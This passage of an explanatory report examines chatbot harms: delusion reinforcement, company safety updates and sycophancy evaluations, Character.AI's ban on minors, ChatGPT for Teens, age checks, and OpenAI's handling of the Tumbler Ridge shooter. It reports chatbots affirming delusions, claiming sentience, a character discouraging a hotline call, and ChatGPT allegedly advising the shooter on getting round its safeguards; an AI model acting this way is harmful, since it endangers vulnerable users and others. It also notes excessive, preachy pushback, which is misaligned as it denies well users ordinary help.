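A user's delusions about other people can also endanger someone who never used the chatbot. A woman suing under the name Doe alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a man who was stalking her. She says OpenAI called her abuse report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

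### What the companies changed and measured

OpenAI's October 2025 update, which also changed how ChatGPT handled suicidal users, added guidance on psychosis and mania. Under this guidance, ChatGPT should acknowledge a person's feelings without affirming beliefs that have no basis in reality. In OpenAI's example, a user fears that planes flying over the house are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT responds with sympathy but says plainly that no aircraft can do that.

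The company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.01% of messages contain such signs. It measured the effect of the update in the same three ways as for suicide.

| Measurement | Compared with | Result for psychosis, mania and similar symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Undesired replies in live traffic (estimate) | August version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer |
| Undesired replies as judged by clinicians (677 replies) | GPT-4o | 39% fewer |
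| Replies that met the standard in an automated test | August version of GPT-5 | 92%, up from 27% |

The most worrying number in the table is the 27% for the model that OpenAI introduced in August 2025 to replace GPT-4o. Nearly three-quarters of that model's replies in difficult conversations fell short, so moving users off GPT-4o would not have been enough without the later update. The clinicians, again using GPT-4o as the baseline, found a much smaller improvement than the automated evaluation did. They counted 39% fewer bad replies, which still leaves most of them.

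Google announced its changes in April 2026, a month after the Gavalas suit. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) says Google has trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs, and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". Google also introduced a simpler link to crisis hotlines that, once shown, stays visible for the rest of the conversation. The post includes no test results. It lists protections against Gemini simulating intimacy or claiming human attributes under measures for minors, but the Gavalas case, which is largely about an intimate persona, involved an adult.

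In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and encouraging delusions. In these tests, one Claude model plays the user in long scenarios and another grades the replies, and staff spot-check the grades. But when Anthropic had the newer models continue real conversations in which older Claude models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the small Haiku 4.5 37%.

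Opus 4.5 did far better in the similar test on mental health struggles, probably because a message about suicide gives the model a clear signal to change its behaviour that is missing when a conversation slowly becomes too agreeable. For delusions, the 10% score matters more than the scores on fresh scenarios, because people like Lines and Soelberg talked to a chatbot for weeks or months.

Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who came to harm. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

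Memory profiles barely affected the newer Claude 4.6 Opus in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. This is encouraging, but a one-paragraph profile is a far weaker test than months of delusional conversation.

### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) filed two suits, for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, alleging that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with "AI-induced psychosis". The Lines complaint makes the weaker claim that GPT-4o was an accelerant, which implies that a problem already existed.

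The opposing explanation is that people who are already unwell turn to chatbots, just as earlier generations worked radio and television into their delusions. OpenAI leaned toward this explanation in October 2025, when it noted that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so a growing user base will include people who have them. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, which could be true even if ChatGPT made nobody ill. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, which is several times that share.

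Lines's case shows why individual stories rarely establish whether a chatbot caused someone's decline. He had a diagnosis and a manic episode before he told ChatGPT that he might be Jesus, so the chatbot probably did not start his illness. He alleges that constant use cost him sleep and cut him off from friends. But mania makes people sleep less and talk more, so the long nights of chatting could have been a cause of his decline, a symptom of it, or both. Even Soelberg's estate describes the delusional world as one he was "more than ready to believe".

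There is better evidence that chatbots can worsen an existing delusion than that they create psychosis in healthy people. In the transcripts, models offer new false details and reassure users who express doubt, which very likely has some effect on someone in a manic episode. It is much harder to know whether that person would have recovered sooner with a better chatbot or without one.

A study that began following people before they became ill could help. Researchers would recruit people at high risk of psychosis and similar people at low risk, record their chatbot use and symptoms every week, and check which changed first. With access to the chats, they could also see whether a new false belief appeared first in the user's messages or the model's. Some doubt would remain, because early, unnoticed symptoms might lead a person to use a chatbot more.

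A randomised trial would deal with that problem. Researchers could not ethically give people a chatbot they expected to harm them, but a company could give some users an extra safeguard against reinforcing delusions and leave others with the current product. If the safeguard reduced later episodes of psychosis, the chatbot's replies must have been contributing to them.

Such a trial would need about 500,000 people in each group if 0.07% of users without the safeguard show signs of psychosis or mania and the safeguard cuts this by a fifth, to 0.056%. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Few hospitals or universities could run a trial this large, but OpenAI has more than enough users and already compares versions of its models on some of them. The trial would also need data on outcomes from outside the chats, such as consenting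 users' medical records, because a more sceptical chatbot might just lead people to stop mentioning their beliefs.

The natural experiments available so far are poor substitutes for controlled experiments. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o lasted only a few days. The people still using GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it had chosen it, so they may have differed from other users in many ways.

### The cost of correction

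A model that pushes back more will sometimes push back on people who are well. Anthropic attributes Haiku 4.5's better score at correcting course to training that emphasised pushback. Testers sometimes found the pushback excessive, and Anthropic reduced it in Opus 4.5, which it thinks probably explains the larger model's low score. OpenAI, under similar pressure, promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" when it announced GPT-4o's retirement.

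Users who dislike the safer product may also leave it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people trying to recreate the model. OpenAI's retirement notice left GPT-4o available to outside developers. If the most attached users move to such versions, they may lose ChatGPT's crisis features as well as the newer model's scepticism. That risk is a reason for companies to help attached users through the change, though not a good argument for keeping a harmful default. OpenAI gave users only two weeks' notice, which was short.

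Wrongly treating someone as ill is a more serious problem. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 630 people and wrongly flag about 10,000, so roughly 94% of its flags would be false. Many of the people wrongly flagged would be discussing religion, grief or fiction. Two weeks before Lines wrote that he might be Jesus, he asked whether Mormon scripture calls Christ the son of man, a question any student of religion might ask.

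Some of the frightening claims users make to chatbots are true. A November 2026 lawsuit reported by Law360 alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a woman's delusion that her husband was abusive. But many women who tell a chatbot that their husbands are abusive are describing real abuse, and the chatbot can't investigate. Treating them as delusional could discourage them from getting help.

The approach OpenAI and Google now describe avoids some of this, because a model can respond seriously to someone's fear without confirming the belief behind it or suggesting an illness. It can ask what else might explain an event and encourage the person to talk to someone they trust, which does little harm if the user is healthy. Stronger measures, such as ending a conversation or alerting another person, need much better evidence that the user is in danger.

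## Character.AI, ChatGPT and the separate treatment of minors

Companies have mainly changed how chatbots reply to adults, but for minors they have also changed who may use them and whether a parent hears about a crisis. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from chatting freely with its characters, while OpenAI kept them on ChatGPT and added restrictions. Both approaches work only if the company knows which users are minors, and there is little public evidence that it does.

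### The death of Sewell Setzer

Users design Character.AI's characters and have made more than 10 million. The company described the service as safe for anyone aged 13 or over. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations on the platform. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, its financial backer. She alleged that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that Character.AI caused her son's breakdown and death, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*.

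Character.AI responded with stricter moderation, better detection of conversations about self-harm and more control over how minors used the chatbots, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. Its further measures in December 2024 included a pop-up link to the US suicide prevention lifeline and a reminder after an hour of chatting, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. The company also promised that parents would soon be able to see how long their children spent on the site and which characters they talked to most.

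Reporters at the technology site Futurism tested the platform shortly after Garcia sued. They found many characters devoted to suicide, some of which claimed expertise in preventing it but romanticised it in conversation. When a reporter wanted to seek human help, one character took offence and argued against contacting a hotline, and a hotline link can do little for a teenager if the character they came to talk to argues against using it.

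### The end of open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then they could chat for at most two hours a day. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, linked the decision to lawsuits and pressure from regulators. The announcement came a day after two US senators announced a bill to bar minors from companion chatbots.

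Character.AI said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). This concern is more serious than those the earlier measures addressed. If the harm comes from becoming attached to a character, filters that remove bad replies won't prevent it. Minors made up about 10% of the company's 20 million users, though that figure may leave out minors who had registered as adults.

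Teenagers could still read old chats, create characters, and make videos, stories and streams with them, according to techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, a copy of a report in The Verge. These features keep some creative play but not the private conversation. Researchers who study how young people use such apps argue in Childmags' *How do teens really use AI companions?* that the ban also ended creative and emotionally expressive experiments.

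Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that teenagers who lost a companion too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*). Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that some heavy users were distressed as the ban began. Such distress could mean that the chatbot was helping or that the user had come to depend on it. The daily limit gave teenagers just under four weeks to adjust, which partly answers Halpern's concern, but we would need follow-up data on the heaviest users to know whether that was long enough.

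In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and several others over harm to teenagers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. A federal judge had let Garcia's case proceed, but because of the settlement no jury will decide whether the chatbots contributed to Setzer's death.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The company still held user data, including conversations from before the ban. The 42 attorneys general who tried to block its sale said the data covered 2.1 million American accounts belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré (2026), *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The opening bid of $10 million put no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong (2026),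 *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the same bidder had won the chatbot platform with an offer of more than $32 million. Its chief executive said the new owner was committed to keeping users safe. But Character.AI imposed the ban on itself, so the new owner could reverse it wherever the law allows.

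Meta has also begun to exclude minors from some of its chatbot products. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors From Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* describes tests in the spring of 2025 in which accounts registered to minors could no longer open AI Studio, Instagram's platform for making and finding chatbots. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls, though teenagers could still use its general assistant.

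### Parental controls and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. A parent and a teenager link their accounts when one accepts the other's invitation. The parent can set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and can switch off voice mode, memory, image generation and the use of the teenager's chats for training. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent gets a notification, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

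Parents can't read their teenager's conversations. If software detects possible signs of acute distress, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. OpenAI says it shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. These alerts were available for teenagers more than seven months before adults got a similar feature, trusted contact. Adults choose who is alerted, but a teenager's alert goes to a parent, who may be contributing to the distress.

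Common Sense Media (2025), a US group that reviews technology for families, still rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would start predicting users' ages and automatically give those it judged to be under 18 a service with more protections. It expanded that service on 18 August 2026 as ChatGPT for Teens.

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes extra protections on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content, along with break reminders and homework tools. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. OpenAI also launched parental alerts about eating disorders on 10 September.

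Most of these protections work without a linked parent. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, said the company aimed to make the product safe "even if you don't use parental controls" (Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*). That is sensible because the families who most need the controls may never set them up, as with trusted contact.

### How companies work out a user's age

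The simplest form of age assurance is asking users their age. This costs little and collects little data, but it only works if users answer truthfully. In October 2025, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, questioned Character.AI and three other companion services, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. None had robust age checks. They relied mainly on the age users gave at sign-up or on app store ratings. Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026.

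A company can instead predict a user's age from their behaviour. OpenAI's prediction is based on how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and the age they gave. Character.AI uses the characters a user chooses, along with other data. Most users don't have to do anything, but the company has to analyse everyone's behaviour, including that of adults.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports a test of OpenAI's model on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young teenagers entered about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty, summer camp and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen version. Even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it, the account kept its adult settings.

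A few accounts are not enough to estimate an error rate, and a week may be too short for a system that looks at long-term habits. Some people who write that they are 13 are joking, writing fiction or asking on a child's behalf. Still, a direct statement of age is about the clearest signal OpenAI could get, and the company could at least have asked those users to confirm their age.

Face estimation software guesses a person's age from a selfie. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated such programs in 2024, even the most accurate was off by about three years on average on one large set of photographs. An error of that size makes it hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A company can ask everyone who looks younger than, say, 25 for an identity document, which catches more minors but inconveniences many young adults. Documents are more reliable than face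 estimation, but some adults have none, and checking them means collecting sensitive data.

Common Sense Media says OpenAI has published no data that would let outsiders check individual features of ChatGPT for Teens, so the error rate of its age prediction is unknown. Even a fairly accurate model could make many mistakes. Suppose a service has 20 million users, a tenth of them minors, as Character.AI reported, and its model correctly classifies 90% of each group. The model would flag 1.8 million minors and miss 200,000. It would also wrongly flag 1.8 million adults, so half of the people it flagged would be adults.

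If Character.AI mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult loses open-ended chat until they prove their age to Persona, an outside verification company. ChatGPT still works for adults whom OpenAI misjudges, with restrictions they can remove by verifying their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). Because its mistakes disrupt adults less, OpenAI can more easily treat users of uncertain age as minors. A child whom either company mistakes for an adult gets the adult product, which on ChatGPT means no alerts to parents.

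### How ChatGPT for Teens performed in tests

Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after. ChatGPT refused all sexual and romantic roleplay and generally withheld information that could help someone hurt themselves. Reviewers, including child psychiatrists, judged much of its writing about mental health clinically sound.

The psychiatrists had decided in advance that teenagers who sent 201 of the mental health prompts should get a referral to help. Testers entered these prompts before and after the launch on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

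| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% could easily be due to chance, but the fall in hotline referrals is probably real. On suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most, the share of replies that named one dropped from 88% to 77%. The teen settings may not be the cause, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September. Nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to these prompts also asked a question before the launch, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterwards.

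The parental alerts did worse. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and had explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No alerts ever arrived, though OpenAI aims to send them within an hour. OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others had been linked for longer.

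Accounts that testers used for weeks did trigger alerts. Two arrived before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. Two more arrived after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. The results fit that explanation, but reviewers may instead have dismissed short scripted conversations as tests. Only OpenAI's records could show which explanation is right. Either way, parents can't assume their child is safe because they haven't received an alert.

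OpenAI's human review takes time but protects teenagers from needless alerts. One of the fictional teenagers in the test had an abusive father, and alerting him could have put a real child in that situation in more danger. In Common Sense Media's tests of mental health apps for teenagers, however, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps serve far fewer people than ChatGPT does.

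It is also unclear how many families use the controls. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked OpenAI to reveal how many parents and teenagers had linked accounts, how long alerts take and how often the system misses a case. They noted that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't turn them on. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, OpenAI now cites its age-specific protections in response to the eight states suing it, so favorable figures would help its case.

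### Exclusion or a restricted service

An advantage of excluding minors is that it doesn't rely on the chatbot getting every reply right. ChatGPT for Teens turned down a tester who confessed a crush, but then suggested that they keep chatting as friends. When a tester said that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied that the tester didn't have to stop. These replies would be harmless for most teenagers, but a lonely one could become attached even if no message broke an obvious rule.

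The main argument against excluding minors is that teenagers may move to less careful services. eSafety found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to crisis support when they detected self-harm, and that Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff. A teenager who left Character.AI for one of them would probably have had less protection. Regulation can restrict access to some of these services. After eSafety's inquiry, Chub AI withdrew from Australia and Chai began requiring a subscription for its companions. It is not known how many teenagers moved to these services.

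Researchers could use the ban as a natural experiment by comparing Character.AI users who were a few months short of 18 in November 2025 with those who had just turned 18. The two groups should be very similar except that only the younger one lost open-ended chat, so later differences in their mental health or use of other chatbots would probably reflect the ban. The study would need users' consent and data from outside Character.AI, and minors who had registered as adults would blur the comparison.

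Losing support is a bigger worry when minors are excluded from general assistants. The RAND survey found that most young people who ask a chatbot for advice when upset tell nobody. Excluding minors from ChatGPT would also take away help with homework. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. Exclusion therefore makes more sense for services built mainly around a relationship with a character than for ChatGPT. This is a reason to improve ChatGPT's restricted service for minors, which current evidence suggests works only in part.

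Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and blanket bans are ineffective, and prefers parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards. But safeguards for minors don't protect a minor whom the company mistakes for an adult. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, argues that age checks should be compulsory. Child safety advocates praised Character.AI's ban when the company announced it, but the plan also raised questions about how the company would verify ages (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025)). A reasonable compromise would be to treat users as minors when the evidence of their age is unclear, ask for proof only from those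 who want the restrictions lifted, and delete the proof afterwards.

Neither approach helps adults. Carrier, Gordon, Lines, Soelberg and Gavalas were all over 18, so even perfect age checks would have left them on the standard product. Yet some of the rules for teenagers have little to do with age. OpenAI tells ChatGPT not to imply to teenagers that it is conscious, but Gavalas was 36 when he allegedly believed that Gemini was conscious. Adults have a stronger claim than teenagers to decide what to read and whom to talk to. That is a good reason not to ban them from companion chatbots or alert their relatives without consent, but it is a poor reason to let a chatbot tell someone in distress that it is conscious.

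## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and when a company calls the police

A company can tell a parent or a trusted contact when a user is a danger to themselves, but if the user may attack someone else, it has to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025 over Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old from Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. It banned her account but did not contact the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

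### From the ban to the attack

Over several days that June, Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations and sent them to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed them, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The managers decided not to. OpenAI told the newspaper that her activity had not met its threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

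After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users failed to find. On 10 February 2026, by then 18, she shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack, but found the second account only after her name became public.

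The police had gone to Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025. In the two years before the attack, they had seized guns there and then returned them to their lawful owner. A relative said the police returned the guns about a month before the shooting.

A call from OpenAI could have saved lives, but nobody can show that it would have, and this history makes its likely effect harder to judge. In June 2025 the police had good reason to take a call seriously, and it might have affected the decision to return the guns. But officers who knew about the shooter's illness and the guns did not prevent the attack, and in February they did not know where the main weapon used at the school had come from.

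### OpenAI's promises to Canada

Four Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. She said that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what they could see in June, but that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its newer rules.

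O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which software flags possible violence. She also promised that ChatGPT would direct users in distress to help in their region. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that regulation could follow if OpenAI did not act quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*. Canada now has a bill, C-34, on chatbots in a crisis.

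In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". A few days later the company published an account of how it handles threats of violence. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the account for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge or any other attack linked to ChatGPT.

### The lawsuits and the chat logs

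By early September, OpenAI faced 30 new lawsuits over the shooting, as Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). Survivors and victims' families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). This allegation goes further than the newspaper account, in which some employees urged the company to call the police. A formal recommendation from the people assigned to judge the case would be stronger evidence of negligence than a disagreement among a dozen colleagues.

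The week before, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where many witnesses and records are and where the police, schools and mental health services involved operate. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, answered that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report. Both points are reasonable, and they reflect different explanations of the deaths. The province blames a decision made in San Francisco, while OpenAI wants the court to consider local institutions as well.

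That September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting round its safeguards. In November, it reported that ChatGPT had also praised a weapon accessory she had made and suggested improvements. OpenAI tried in court to keep the logs of the conversations sealed, citing privacy, the police investigation and a US law on electronic communications.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of that request on 3 December. She noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed narrow redactions, including of advice about weapons. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' communications, applies to ChatGPT. Her finding concerned court records,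 but if other judges agree, AI companies will find it harder to use that law to withhold conversations.

Newly unredacted complaints became public the following week. The families allege that in the spring of 2025 Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT she enjoyed thinking about carrying out an attack with many casualties. She allegedly also said she had access to guns, discussed specific places and wrote that she would attack one of them. *'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was taking her seriously but would not call the police. The families also allege that ChatGPT discussed how people online would see her after a mass shooting.

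The central factual question is which of these messages the reviewers read in June. The decision not to call the police is hard to defend under almost any threshold if they saw a user with guns name a place and state an intention to attack it, but easier to understand if they saw only violent scenarios that looked like fiction. The complaints date one conversation about her future reputation to about six months before the attack, so it would have come after the ban and presumably on the second account. A court will therefore need to know whether OpenAI's software flagged that account too, and what happened next.

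OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These figures suggest that the model often followed its rules, but they also weaken OpenAI's position, because 1,800 refusals is very unusual for one person and a company can count refusals without reading any messages.

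The plaintiffs also allege that an autumn 2025 update made violent material easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that she disliked the new version, said she would switch to another AI tool and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). If so, the stricter model may have stopped giving her what she wanted, but OpenAI lost most of its chance to notice how dangerous she was becoming.

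### How OpenAI decides whether to call

According to OpenAI's April post, software flags possible violations using classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. Human reviewers then consider the user's behaviour over time and dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A ban can extend to the person's other accounts, and users can appeal.

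If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI staff investigate it in more depth and use structured criteria to assess the overall risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. OpenAI has not published the criteria, so outsiders can't apply them.

Since June 2025, OpenAI has changed the evidence it requires for a referral. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to find a risk of violence, though the risk must still be imminent and credible. O'Leary's letter dates the work with outside experts to "several months" earlier, so OpenAI may have begun revising its criteria before the shooting. If so, it could have reviewed again the accounts it had recently banned for violence, including Van Rootselaar's.

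The word "imminent" remains a problem because the attack came eight months after the ban. Even a reviewer who had predicted it in June could have concluded that it was not imminent. OpenAI says it would now refer the account, so it must be reading the word loosely or giving more weight to other signs. A standard such as "a credible risk of serious violence" would describe that practice more accurately, but it would cover many more people.

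Knowing how a case ended also makes it easy to say that it would now qualify for a report to police. OpenAI could test this by taking conversations from a random sample of accounts it had banned over violence, adding those of Van Rootselaar and other known attackers, and removing the names. Reviewers would then apply the new criteria without knowing the outcomes. The results would show whether the reviewers identified the attackers and how many other people OpenAI would have reported.

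### How many referrals would be right

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the number of users who aren't planning an attack matters. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, a little more than the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and 100 of them are planning an attack in a given year. The software flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. Reviewers then report 90% of the correctly flagged users to the police, along with 1% of the wrongly flagged ones.

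| Stage | People planning an attack | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | about 1 billion |
| Flagged by software | 90 | about 100,000 |
| Referred to the police after review | 81 | about 1,000 |

The company would refer about 1,081 people to the police. Of these, 81 (7.5%) would be attackers, and about 1,000 would have no plan to attack anyone. The company would miss another 19 attackers. These figures are for very good detectors and reviewers, probably better than any company has.

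Loosening the criteria produces more false referrals for each additional attacker identified. If the reviewers instead passed on 95% of the true cases and 2% of the false ones, they would refer four or five more attackers and another 1,000 people who were not planning anything. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on what the police do with a referral. Armed officers at the door can do an innocent person lasting harm, while a discreet records check does very little.

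The result also depends on the invented number of attackers. With 1,000 instead of 100, about 45% of referrals would be right. The calculation also counts a referral as right only if the person was planning an attack. That is too strict, because police may instead find stalking, illegal weapons or abuse at home.

OpenAI used to make far fewer referrals than in this example. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that it typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and that some staff had pushed for more while its legal team argued for users' privacy (Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarises the report). If 100 users were planning attacks, a company that made 30 referrals would miss at least 70 of them.

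The number has since risen sharply. OpenAI disclosed on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). At that pace it would make over 800 a year, at least 27 times the older figure. The looser criteria may explain much of the increase, but so may better detection or a difference in what the two figures count.

OpenAI said these referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not report how many led to arrests, which countries' police received them, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without the outcomes, readers cannot tell whether the referrals prevented many attacks or frightened many families.

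### Two referrals that led to arrests

In one referral, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. Federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May 2026. The woman had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026).

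This referral seems to have worked. The police found a frightened woman and evidence that did not depend on the chatbot. But the man had identified his target and given a deadline, so the case provides little evidence about the harder ones for which OpenAI loosened its criteria.

In a less clear case in Brazil, OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI alerted Brazil's justice ministry, and the man spent 54 days in custody. A court then released him with an electronic tag and barred him from approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo.

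The police officer who read the Florida man's messages also noted that ChatGPT's replies were missing. Without them, police may not be able to tell whether a violent sentence was a threat, a line in a story or an answer to something the chatbot asked. The replies can also show whether the chatbot encouraged a plan, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in not revealing that. If the company refers someone to the police, it should send both sides of the relevant conversation.

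### Requests from the police are a separate count

OpenAI also publishes figures on government requests for user data, which people could easily confuse with referrals. Requests come from police who are already investigating someone, whereas OpenAI makes referrals on its own initiative, about people the police may never have heard of.

| Type of request | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
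|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as names and payment records | 224 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 28 |

The figures for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. For the earlier period, OpenAI also reported that it gave data to the police in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. Police normally need a warrant to get the content of a conversation. In an emergency they may ask without one, but they have to explain why there is no time to get a warrant and how the data would prevent death or serious injury.

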